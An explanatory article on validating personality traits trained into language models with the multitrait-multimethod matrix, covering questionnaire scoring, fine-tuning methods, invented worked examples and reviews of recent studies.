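# Multitrait-multimethod validation of personality traits trained into language models

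## Personality traits, questionnaires and trait training

Multitrait-multimethod validation checks whether a psychological test measures the trait its makers intended. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed it in 1959 for tests that people take. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the scores. Two measures of the same trait should agree, and measures of different traits should not all rise and fall together.

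Researchers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write and answer as an extraverted person would, or a disagreeable one. To check whether the training worked, they usually give the model a personality questionnaire. If a model trained to be extraverted now scores higher on extraversion, they count the training as a success, but the higher score is weaker evidence than it seems.

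*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological measurement to language models, defines a model's personality as a systematic pattern in its responses that psychological tests can detect. The review makes no claim about feelings or an inner life behind the pattern. This definition is enough for experiments on trait training.

### The Big Five and HEXACO

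A trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness, as opposed to a passing state, such as being nervous this morning. Psychologists most often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide each of them into three narrower facets, which give a good idea of what the names cover:

- Extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy. A typical questionnaire item is "Is talkative".
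- Agreeableness: compassion, respectfulness, trust in others.
- Conscientiousness: organization, productiveness, responsibility. A typical item is "Does a thorough job".
- Neuroticism, which Soto and John prefer to call negative emotionality: anxiety, depression, volatile moods.
- Openness to experience: intellectual curiosity, a feeling for art, creative imagination.

The main rival scheme, HEXACO, has six traits: emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and an extra one, honesty-humility. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* (Lee and Ashton) describes people who score high on honesty-humility as avoiding manipulating others for gain, feeling little temptation to break rules and having no interest in luxury or special status. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example item for this trait: "I would never accept a bribe,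 even if it were very large."

The Big Five and HEXACO define some similar traits differently. HEXACO agreeableness is largely about forgiveness and keeping one's temper, so an irritable person scores low on it. In the Big Five, irritability counts mainly towards neuroticism. HEXACO emotionality includes fear of physical danger and sentimental attachment to other people. Someone who trains a model on Big Five agreeableness and then tests it with a HEXACO questionnaire is therefore measuring a somewhat different trait with the same name, so a modest result would not prove that the training had failed.

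### Questionnaires and how to score them

Psychologists call a personality questionnaire an inventory. It consists of short statements, called items, and the respondent rates how well each one fits. When the respondent is a language model, the researcher puts the item and the answer scale into the prompt and records the answer. This method is called self-report because the model answers items about itself. Five inventories come up often.

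| Inventory | Items | Traits | Items per trait | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI (Big Five Inventory) | 44 | Big Five | 8 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| BFI-2 | 60 | Big Five | 12 | 1 to 5 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | Big Five | 24 | 1 to 5 |
| TIPI (Ten-Item Personality Inventory) | 10 | Big Five | 2 | 1 to 7 |
| HEXACO-100 | 100 | HEXACO | 16 | 1 to 5 |

The HEXACO-100 has sixteen items for each of its six traits and four more that measure altruism. Altruism overlaps with several of the six traits, and Lee and Ashton leave its items out of the six trait scores. The IPIP in IPIP-NEO-120 stands for the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of items. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut an older 300-item inventory to 120 items, using the answers of 21,588 people who had filled in the long version online.

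Scoring is simple arithmetic with one catch. *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a reference sheet with the items and the scoring key, assigns eight items to extraversion. Take three of them and suppose that a model gives these answers, where 1 means "disagree strongly" and 5 means "agree strongly":

- Item 1, "Is talkative": 4
- Item 6, "Is reserved": 2
- Item 36, "Is outgoing, sociable": 5

Agreeing with "Is reserved" indicates low extraversion, so the item is reverse-keyed. The scorer subtracts the answer from 6, which turns an answer of 2 into a 4. Averaging this with the other two answers, 4 and 5, gives an extraversion score of (4 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.33. On a 7-point scale, the scorer subtracts from 8. The scoring page *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* gives an example with a 5 on "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and a 2 on "Reserved, quiet". The 2 becomes a 6, so the extraversion score is (5 +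 6) / 2 = 5.5.

Reverse-keyed items, if there are enough of them, also guard against respondents who agree with everything. Soto and John gave every BFI-2 scale equal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, so someone who answers 5 throughout gets exactly 3 on each trait. Johnson chose not to balance the IPIP-NEO-120, where 75% of the extraversion items but only 29% of the agreeableness items are positively keyed. Answering 5 throughout that questionnaire gives 4.0 for extraversion and about 2.2 for agreeableness, which could be mistaken for a real difference in personality. Johnson defended his choice by saying he had seen little convincing evidence that such habits matter much in personality measurement, but he was writing about people, and his defence may not hold for language models.

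### How researchers train a trait into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller body of material so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Trait training is additional fine-tuning with an unusual goal, which is to give the model a particular personality trait.

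In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect examples of the behaviour they want. For extraversion, these might be questions about the weekend paired with excited, sociable replies. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the example replies more probable. The examples can come from people (for instance, essays by writers who also took a personality test), from another language model, or from a questionnaire. The source limits what researchers can conclude from a later test score.

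Preference training uses two replies to each prompt, one that fits the desired trait better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred reply more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it is under a frozen copy of the starting model. A setting controls how strongly the training holds the new model close to that copy. Often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, decides which reply is better. *FATE-5* (2026) trained models towards chosen Big Five scores, using one judge to build the preference pairs and different ones to score the finished models. If the same judge did both, a model could score well simply by producing the kind of reply that judge rates highly.

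Supervised fine-tuning and DPO have different training objectives, but with either method researchers can choose which weights to train, and they often leave the model's original weights unchanged. Instead, they can train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds a small correction to some of the model's tables of weights. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trainable numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which makes it easy to compare the model with and without the training.

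A soft prompt changes even less. The model first turns the words of an ordinary prompt into lists of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of such lists that training finds directly and the researcher places before the user's text. These lists need not correspond to actual words.

The researcher also has to say how much of the trait the model should have. The simplest target is a label, high or low. With five traits, that makes 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports how many cases out of 32 passed its questionnaire test. A more precise target is a number, such as 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A numerical target requires two checks instead of one: whether the measured score rises with the target, and whether it matches the target. Suppose a researcher asks for 20, 50 and 80 and measures 45, 50 and 55. The correlation between target and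 score is perfect, but the model misses the lowest and highest targets by 25 points each.

### What a high score can mean

A psychologist who gives someone a questionnaire did not create that person's extraversion. But an experimenter who fine-tunes a model chooses both the trait and the training text, and may take the text from the same questionnaire later used to test the model. Unlike the psychologist, the experimenter can also make as many copies of the subject as the budget allows and test them before and after training. If two copies differ only in their training, then the training caused any reliable difference between their scores, though what that difference consists of remains open.

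If training raises a model's extraversion score on the BFI from 3.1 to 3.5, the score alone is not enough to determine what changed. The model may have acquired a general disposition, in which case its emails and stories should also have become more sociable. It may have learned test answers, such as giving "talkative" a 5, with little else changed. Or it may have learned a habit of answering, such as agreeing strongly with every statement. The BFI extraversion scale has five positively keyed items and three reversed ones, so that habit alone gives (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 3.5.

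One good remedy is a held-out inventory, a questionnaire whose items the researchers didn't use in fine-tuning, but the inventories resemble one another. Item 6 of the *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI) is "Reserved, quiet", and the BFI has both "Is reserved" and "Tends to be quiet". A model that had learned answers to the BFI would need very little generalization to pass the TIPI. The questionnaires may also have been in the models' original training text, since that text comes from the internet. Yost and colleagues, citing work by Han and colleagues, warn that scores on well-known inventories may reflect memorization.

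*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks of language models with set personalities, cites evidence that personality questionnaire scores shift with the wording of the items, their order and the preceding conversation. A personality that passes the questionnaire may therefore fade during a long exchange. The study checks its own models' personalities by questionnaire and states that it claims nothing beyond those results. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites a finding by Salecha and colleagues that models give more socially desirable answers once they can infer they are being tested.

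Psychologists have terms for the evidence that would separate these possibilities. Suppose that pupils have two scores for spelling and two for arithmetic, one from a written test and one from their teacher's judgement. If the pupils who do well on the spelling test are also the ones the teacher considers good spellers, the spelling measures have convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same trait agree. If the pupils who score well in spelling are often not the ones who score well in arithmetic, there is discriminant validity, which is evidence that the measures of the two subjects are distinct. If the teacher gives pupils with neat handwriting higher marks in both subjects, that part of the marks is method variance, which comes from the way a trait is measured and not from the trait itself.

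Method variance can inflate the agreement between two questionnaires. When one person fills in both, any errors in that person's self-image can affect both sets of answers. Johnson compared the IPIP-NEO-120 with a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R, completed by the same adults. For the five broad traits, the correlations between the two ranged from .76 to .87. When acquaintances rated these adults on the BFI instead, the correlations with the IPIP-NEO-120 fell to between .33 and .57. Johnson had expected a drop, partly because the BFI defines the traits a little differently and partly because another person was doing the rating.

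For a fine-tuned model, agreement between two questionnaires is easier to get than agreement between a questionnaire and a text-based trait rating, which is a score that people, another language model or a word count gives to text the model has written. Johnson's figures suggest that researchers should not expect questionnaire scores and text-based ratings to match closely even when the trait is real, since they don't in people.

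Discriminant validity needs a similar allowance because real traits overlap. The IPIP-NEO-120 counts self-consciousness, with items such as "Find it difficult to approach others", as part of neuroticism. In Johnson's largest sample, of 619,150 people, a factor analysis, which groups scales that vary together, linked self-consciousness strongly to low extraversion (a loading of −.73, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect link) and not at all to the neuroticism factor (.00). A model trained to be more extraverted should probably score lower on those items, which would lower its neuroticism score even though the training did not target neuroticism. Such a change in an untargeted trait is called spillover, and in this case it would count in favour of the training. An equal fall in conscientiousness would be much harder to explain.

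## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works for fine-tuned models

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put all the correlations between measures in one table and compared them with each other. They set no fixed cut-off for how closely two measures of a trait should agree or how much two traits could overlap.

### The matrix and its four criteria

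Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the trait from the method variance, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods. The correlations among the scores then fall into four kinds:

- Same trait, same method. This is reliability, the agreement of a measure with a repetition of itself. These values form the reliability diagonal.
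- Same trait, different methods. These values form the validity diagonal.
- Different traits, same method. Campbell and Fiske called each group of these a heterotrait-monomethod triangle.
- Different traits, different methods, in the heterotrait-heteromethod triangles. The two scores share neither a trait nor a method, so these correlations should be the lowest.

A block is the part of the table that belongs to one method or to one pair of methods. A monomethod block contains a reliability diagonal and the triangle next to it, and a heteromethod block contains a validity diagonal with a triangle on each side. Campbell and Fiske asked four things of the whole table:

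1. The values in the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods.
3. Each of them should also be higher than the correlations of the same score with different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern in every triangle. If agreeableness and conscientiousness are the closest pair on the questionnaire, they should be the closest pair everywhere.

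The first criterion is evidence of convergent validity and the other three of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed even the seemingly easy test of whether a trait correlates more strongly with itself across methods than with unrelated scores. They thought that failing the same-method comparison was probably typical. In a 1934 study that they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while a word-association test of courtesy correlated with the courtesy ratings at only .13. The children seem to have rated whether they liked a classmate, regardless of which trait they were asked about.

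Full matrices were rare in 1959, when most researchers had measured either one trait by two methods or several traits by one method. Trait-training studies can easily have the same limitation. A study that trains all five traits but tests the models on a single questionnaire has no second method, so it can't distinguish a trait from a habit of answering questions in a certain way.

### A worked example

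The numbers in this matrix are invented. A researcher has trained 30 models towards different personality profiles. Each model has two scores for each of extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and conscientiousness (C), one from a questionnaire (Q) and one from an LLM judge that read the model's emails (J). Reliabilities are in brackets and the validity diagonal is in bold.

| | Q-E | Q-A | Q-C | J-E | J-A | J-C |
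|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-E | (.90) | | | | | |
| Q-A | .30 | (.88) | | | | |
| Q-C | .25 | .35 | (.85) | | | |
| J-E | **.65** | .22 | .16 | (.84) | | |
| J-A | .20 | **.50** | .26 | .48 | (.80) | |
| J-C | .15 | .28 | **.45** | .42 | .62 | (.75) |

The questionnaire and judge scores correlate moderately for all three traits (.65, .50 and .45). These correlations are well above those between different traits measured by different methods, which range from .15 to .28. Throughout the matrix, agreeableness and conscientiousness have the highest correlation of any pair of traits, and extraversion and conscientiousness have the lowest.

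Extraversion passes the same-method comparison, but agreeableness and conscientiousness fail it because the judge's ratings of the two traits correlate at .62, which is higher than the judge's agreement with the questionnaire on either trait. The two traits correlate at only .35 on the questionnaire, and at .26 and .28 across methods, so the overlap comes mostly from the judge. Perhaps the judge rates polite, tidy emails highly on both traits.

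Campbell and Fiske used the matrix to decide what to fix next. Here the researcher might ask the judge about one trait at a time, or use a different judge, and would have no reason to retrain the models yet.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add a fifth criterion, that the average correlation among traits should be about the same for each method. In the invented matrix, that average is .30 for the questionnaire and .51 for the judge, which also suggests a problem with the judge.

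### Unreliable measures and small samples

Random error lowers correlations, so a weak correlation may mean only that the measures are noisy. Treat a measured score as a true score plus random error. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true score. If the errors of two measures are independent, they add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation r_xy is therefore the true correlation multiplied by √(r_xx × r_yy), where r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. Division reverses this:

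corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

For conscientiousness in the invented matrix, the corrected value is .45 / √(.85 × .75) = .56. The problematic correlation of .62 also needs correcting, which raises it to .62 / √(.80 × .75) = .80 and widens the gap from .17 to .24. Correcting only the validity diagonal therefore makes the measures look better than they are. The formula also assumes independent errors. If the two methods share an error, the correction enlarges that error's contribution to the correlation as well as the trait's.

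It isn't obvious which reliability to use for a fine-tuned model. If the researcher turns off the randomness in the model's word choice, the model gives nearly identical answers each time, so its retest reliability is close to 1 and the formula changes almost nothing. But a second model trained on the same data with a different random seed may score quite differently, so a claim about the training procedure requires a reliability estimated from retrained copies.

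Psychologists have also tried to replace inspection of the matrix with a statistical model. In the general version, each score is a weighted sum of a trait factor, a method factor and error. This version needs at least three traits and three methods, so a questionnaire and one judge are not enough. Three traits and three methods give nine scores, whose 45 variances and covariances are used to estimate 33 parameters: 18 weights, nine error variances and six correlations among factors.

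Fitting the general confirmatory factor model to a multitrait-multimethod matrix often fails. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1991), fitted it to 255 matrices made from the answers of up to 1,556 American schoolboys. Only 24% gave a proper solution. For the rest, the calculation either didn't settle on an answer or produced an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Of 180 simulated matrices, 22% gave a proper solution. Small matrices with few cases failed most often, and in the schoolboy data they always failed.

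Marsh and Bailey cited a recommendation of at least 100 cases, and preferably 200, for simpler factor models, and suspected that multitrait-multimethod models need more. Few people will train 200 language models for a validation study. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* had 32 profiles, and Contreras built a matrix from 25 models.

Adding cases is only part of the remedy for improper solutions. In Marsh and Bailey's simulations, sample size alone explained 2% of the variation in whether a solution was proper, while the choice of statistical model explained 41%. A model that replaces method factors with correlated errors among scores from the same method gave proper solutions for 96% of the simulated matrices. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues, the general model can fail even on data simulated to fit it.

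With a few dozen models, the four criteria and a margin of error are probably the better choice. For 30 models and an observed correlation of .50, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about .17 to .73, so the researcher in the worked example could not be confident that .50 and .62 really differ.

### What counts as a subject

In psychology, the cases in a correlation are usually people. In a trait-training study, the researcher can choose among several kinds of cases, and the meaning of the correlation depends on that choice.

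| Cases | What differs between them | What a correlation across them can show |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled from one model | Random choice of words | Almost nothing about traits |
| Prompts given to one model | The instructions | Whether measures follow the instructions together |
| Seeds | Chance events in training | Whether measures pick up the same accidental differences |
| Target profiles | What the training aimed at | Whether measures follow the trained trait |
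| Base models | Architecture and earlier training | Whether measures rank different models alike |

Repeated answers cause the most trouble because they are so easy to generate. Suppose we train one model to be extraverted and another to be introverted, then sample 500 questionnaire scores and 500 emails from each. The resulting 1,000 pairs cluster around two points, and a straight line fits any two points, so a correlation over these pairs looks more impressive than it is. The pairing within each model is also arbitrary, since questionnaire score 17 and email 17 share only the weights that produced them.

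When a researcher estimates an average from n answers, with m answers from each model and a share ρ of the variance lying between models, the answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten models, 100 answers from each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Collecting another thousand from the same ten models would barely increase that number.

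The sensible procedure is to average each trained model's answers into one score per trait and method, then correlate those scores across models. Repeating the same training with different seeds shows how much a score varies by chance. But if every run has the same target, the trait itself will vary little between models, so correlations across those runs are a poor test of whether the methods agree.

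Even separately trained models aren't fully independent. Thirty-two profiles trained from one base model on text from one other language model share the quirks of both. The results support conclusions about that base model and that text, but generalizing to language models as a whole requires testing more base models.

### The before-and-after matrix

Testing models before and after training allows a more direct version of the matrix, with far fewer models. For each measurement method, the researcher draws up a table with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured trait. The cell in row i and column j is the standardized change in trait j after training on trait i:

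change(i, j) = (mean of trait j after training on trait i − mean of trait j before) / standard deviation of trait j

The diagonal cells show the effects of training on the target traits, and the other cells show spillover to other traits. An extra row for a model trained on neutral text shows drift, which is the change that occurs regardless of the target trait. The numbers below are also invented. Each cell gives the questionnaire result before the slash and the judge's result after it.

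| Trained on | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.8 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Agreeableness | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 1.9 / 0.2 |
| Neutral text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 |

Conscientiousness training had the largest effect on the questionnaire, but the conscientiousness score rises by about 0.5 after any training, including training on neutral text, so the part due to the target is nearer 1.4. The judge's rating changed by only 0.2. Extraversion and agreeableness training had smaller effects on the questionnaire but also changed the emails.

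Campbell and Fiske's criteria apply with little change. For both methods, the diagonal cells should be clearly positive and larger than the other cells in their row and column. The spillover should also have a similar pattern in both tables. Researchers can separate the target effect from drift by also training each trait downwards. If the scale responds equally in both directions, the target effect is half the difference between the upward and downward changes, and the drift is their average. For example, if upward training adds 1.4 and downward training subtracts 0.6, the target effect is 1.0 and the drift is 0.4.

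The size of a standardized effect depends heavily on which standard deviation the study divides by. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) gave a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire to people and to GPT models. The standard deviation for agreeableness was 0.61 among the people and 0.12 across GPT-4 Turbo's responses. A half-point rise is therefore 0.8 standard deviations by the human figure and 4.2 by the model's own. Both are valid, but a study that reports an effect of 4.2 without saying which standard deviation it used will lead readers to overestimate the change.

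### Extreme targets and ceilings

Many experiments train only high and low versions of a trait. This is reasonable for testing whether training has any effect, but it inflates correlations between measures.

Let half the models have a true level of +d and half −d, and let two measures each add their own independent error with variance 1. Each measure then has variance d² + 1, where d² comes from the distance between the groups. The errors are independent, so the covariance between the measures is d² alone. The correlation is

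r = d² / (d² + 1)

For d = 2 this gives 4/5, or 0.8. Within each group, though, the two measures are uncorrelated. A model that scores unusually high for its group on the questionnaire is no more likely than the other models in that group to write unusually sociable emails. The 0.8 shows only that both measures separate the groups.

Other measures can also separate the groups of models. If extraversion training makes replies longer by the same margin, word count will also correlate with the questionnaire at 0.8. To test for more than a difference between groups, the researcher can report the correlation within each group or train models towards intermediate levels. With equal numbers of models at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the two original measures correlate at 0.67, and this correlation also depends on whether they track the intermediate levels.

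Too little variation in a sample lowers correlations, as Campbell and Fiske warned, and too much raises them. The size of a correlation therefore depends partly on how widely the experimenter spaced the targets. A correlation of 0.8 from extreme models, compared with Johnson's 0.33 to 0.57 for people and their acquaintances, doesn't show that personality is easier to measure in language models.

The ends of the answer scale also limit how far training towards an extreme target can move a score. In *Cognitive phantoms*, GPT-4 averaged 4.63 out of 5 on honesty-humility, against 3.58 for people, so training could raise its score by at most 0.37 points. At the other end, *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) found that prompts describing a low level of a trait pushed HEXACO-100 scores towards the minimum of 1. On a scale of sadistic cruelty in *Cognitive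 phantoms*, GPT-4 Turbo scored exactly 1 with a standard deviation of zero, so its score could not correlate with any other measure.

Ceiling effects can hide spillover from one trait to another. If a model's conscientiousness score is 4.9 on a five-point scale before extraversion training, the training can't raise it much, and the near-zero cell in the before-and-after matrix will look like good discriminant validity. A ceiling can also make two methods disagree if the questionnaire score reaches its maximum while the judge can still give higher ratings. Campbell and Fiske considered it a worse problem when the range of scores is restricted unequally across traits than when it is restricted for all of them. It helps to train each trait both up and down and to publish the starting scores.

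### How different a held-out test should be

Researchers use "held-out" for tests that differ from the training material by very different amounts. Here is a rough order from lenient to strict:

1. Reworded items. "Is talkative" becomes "Talks a lot". A pass rules out little beyond memory for exact wording.
2. Unseen items of the same inventory. *Evaluation Drift* has a version of this, with one questionnaire split roughly in half between training and test. The items of one scale are often near-synonyms, so this is only slightly harder than rewording.
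3. Another Big Five inventory. The items have other authors, but the traits and the task of rating statements stay almost the same.
4. HEXACO. The traits themselves have partly different definitions.
5. Another response format, such as the situational judgment tests that Yost and colleagues use, where the respondent chooses what to do in a described situation. A habit of agreeing with statements is no help there.
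6. Free text. The model writes an email or a story, and someone else infers the trait from it.

Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between measures that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between measures that are as different as possible (validity). By that standard, reworded items mostly test reliability. Tests can't be ranked perfectly along this continuum, because switching to HEXACO changes the traits measured, while switching to free text changes the method. So it makes sense to use more than one kind of test, as *FATE-5* does with held-out questionnaires and rated dialogues.

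Free text is the strictest test, but its results depend on the scorer. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), prompted models write life stories from people's HEXACO profiles, and another model answers the questionnaire from the story alone. In a pilot with 50 profiles, the recovered scores correlated with the originals at .747 when the scorer answered all 60 items at once and at .711 when it took one trait at a time. The paper attributes the difference to the scorer using consistency across traits when it sees all the items. That may be true, but such a scorer can also let its impression of one trait affect its scores for others. A higher average correlation with the original scores doesn't rule this out, so the correlations between different traits would need to be checked.

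### HEXACO as a held-out test

Only extraversion, conscientiousness and openness have definitions that support an exact match between the Big Five and HEXACO. A model trained on one of these Big Five traits should show a clear change on the HEXACO scale of the same name. Yost and colleagues describe HEXACO as the Big Five with honesty-humility added, which would suggest five exact matches rather than three.

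Training on Big Five agreeableness should carry over only partly to HEXACO agreeableness, because the HEXACO version emphasizes forgiveness and control of temper. Some of the effect may appear in honesty-humility. A respectful model will probably also be fairly sincere, but agreeableness training need not make it indifferent to luxury.

Big Five neuroticism and HEXACO emotionality both include anxiety, but only neuroticism includes depression and only emotionality includes sentimentality. Training a model to be neurotic should therefore raise its emotionality score less than its neuroticism score on a Big Five test. It should also lower the model's HEXACO agreeableness score, because HEXACO treats irritability as low agreeableness, while the Big Five treats it as part of neuroticism.

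These predictions come from the definitions, not from data on models, but they make HEXACO a more informative test than another Big Five inventory. If agreeableness training raised all the socially desirable HEXACO scales by the same amount, the model would more likely have learned to present itself well than to be agreeable. Partial matches on the predicted scales would be better evidence of agreeableness than full matches on every scale.

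A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that fine-tuned a model towards a trait and then scored it on HEXACO, though one may exist elsewhere. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) and *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* both use the HEXACO-100, but on models whose personality came from a prompt.

### What models know before fine-tuning

A model may know even a held-out questionnaire from its original training text. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this familiarity with four questionnaires: the 44-item BFI and one each on values, moral foundations and dark traits such as narcissism.

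Han and colleagues first gave each model the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the item's text. They scored the reply for similarity of meaning to the real item, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.31. A plain description of the trait that the item measures scores 0.32, so the typical model did no better than someone who knows what the questionnaire is about but has never seen it. GPT-5 scored 0.56. When they removed the key word from an item and asked the models to restore it, the average success rate was 39%, and GPT-5's was 79%.

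The models did far better at classifying items by the trait they measure. Their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.94, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among five traits. Many could also produce a requested score. When told to aim for the lowest, middle or highest score on an item, the models missed by 0.45 points on average and GPT-5 missed by 0.10, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a 5-point scale.

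Han and colleagues' conclusion that models accurately recall questionnaire items is too strong for most of the 21 models, judging by their own baseline. A model can also tell that "Is talkative" is about extraversion without having memorized the BFI, as any competent reader of English can. So the high score for matching items to traits is weak evidence that the questionnaire leaked into the training text.

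This ability is a problem for trait training whatever its origin. A model that has learned from fine-tuning that it should come across as extraverted can recognize the relevant items in any inventory, even a new one, and answer accordingly. New items protect against memorized wording but not against recognition. Only a test where the trait is less obvious, or where the model has to do something other than describe itself, reduces that risk.

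These results may not apply to trait-training experiments. Han and colleagues did not test the IPIP-NEO or HEXACO. The smallest model whose size they give has 14 billion weights, but researchers often fine-tune smaller ones, and within a model family the smaller models generally showed weaker signs of contamination.

### A precedent in prompted models

The closest precedent for a full validation used models that researchers prompted rather than trained. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) examined 18 models. Each answered two Big Five inventories (the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI) and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

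To get variation out of a single model, the researchers combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite holiday is Halloween") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers, making 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They used the same combinations for every test, so they could match each respondent's IPIP-NEO scores with its BFI scores. They gave the model one item at a time and recorded the answer option to which it assigned the highest probability.

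For convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each IPIP-NEO trait with the same trait on the BFI and averaged the five correlations. For discriminant validity, they took each of these five correlations, subtracted the same IPIP-NEO trait's correlations with the other four BFI traits (ignoring minus signs), and averaged the differences. They required an average difference of at least 0.40. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

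| Model | Same trait | Gap | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 | .46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | .56 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 | .43 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 | .46 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 | .44 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 | .19 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | −.24 | .29 |

The six base models, which had no training in following instructions, all had same-trait correlations close to zero. Among the other 12, larger models generally did better, and five of them reached the required gap. Convergence alone isn't enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlation between the two inventories is .84, but its scores for different traits also correlate at .56 on average, so much of the agreement may come from something common to all the traits.

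Requiring a fixed minimum gap can also lead to a different conclusion than Campbell and Fiske's comparison of rows and columns. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, all five same-trait correlations were the highest in their row and column, but the average gap was .39, just under the minimum.

This is a careful study, but both of its methods are self-report questionnaires, so it tests convergence only between similar methods. The 1,250 respondents are based on only 50 biographies, each repeated 25 times with different wording. Both inventories used the same wordings, so a phrase that pushes a model towards agreement could raise its scores on both and add method variance to every correlation.

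Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change the traits, using prompts made from 104 adjectives at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Testing nine levels is better than testing only the two extremes. For 11 of the 12 models they tested, the average rank correlation between requested level and IPIP-NEO score was at least .80. Traits that a prompt didn't mention stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than the others. But a prompt that calls the model "talkative" nearly gives it the answers to an extraversion questionnaire, so this part of the study is like a test with reworded items. They also had four of the more capable models write social media posts, and rated personality shaping in those posts as excellent for all four.

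## Essay training: recovering a whole five-trait profile

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, a May 2026 conference paper, Prateek Rajput and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg trained models on ordinary writing that contained no questionnaire items, then checked whether the trait appeared on a questionnaire. This is a harder test than prompting with trait adjectives. They counted a success only when all five traits were correct together, a stricter standard than most earlier studies used.

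### From student essays to questionnaire answers

The training text was the Essays dataset, which has 2,467 essays of about 770 words, each labelled high or low on every Big Five trait. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), most of the writers were first-year students in introductory psychology classes, who wrote down their thoughts as they came and then filled in the BFI. Their traits are often hard to see in the text. Rajput and colleagues print one essay whose writer is labelled conscientious and agreeable but expects calculus to be boring and calls a neighbour an idiot for playing loud music.

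Each training example pairs a real student's essay with an instruction asking for an essay by a person with that student's profile. The instruction states whether the person is positive or negative in each of the five traits, for example positive in openness and negative in conscientiousness. Rajput and colleagues therefore trained a single model for all 32 profiles and chose the profile with the prompt.

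This training used five models, from Gemma-2-2B (2 billion weights) to GPT-3.5. All five had supervised fine-tuning. The four open models also had DPO and ORPO, a related kind of preference training that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. For these two methods, the preferred reply was an essay with the requested profile, and the rejected reply was a random essay with a different one. The two profiles could differ in a single trait, so the model had a chance to learn small differences.

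The test prompt told the model to answer as if it were positive or negative in each trait, then presented IPIP-NEO items. A trait counted as correct if its score fell on the intended side of 3.0. Because the prompt names the target profile, an untuned model can also pass, so the effect of training has to be measured as an improvement over the untuned model.

### Steadier answers

The first result is that the models' answers varied less after supervised fine-tuning on the essays. Rajput and colleagues used three answer formats (numbers, words and letters) and calculated the spread of the answers over the 32 target profiles. With numbered answers, the spread fell from 1.86 to 1.40 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 1.80 to 1.23 for GPT-3.5. Across models and formats, the reductions range from about 15% to 33%. The paper claims the effect for all five models and for preference training, but its table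 covers only supervised fine-tuning of four models.

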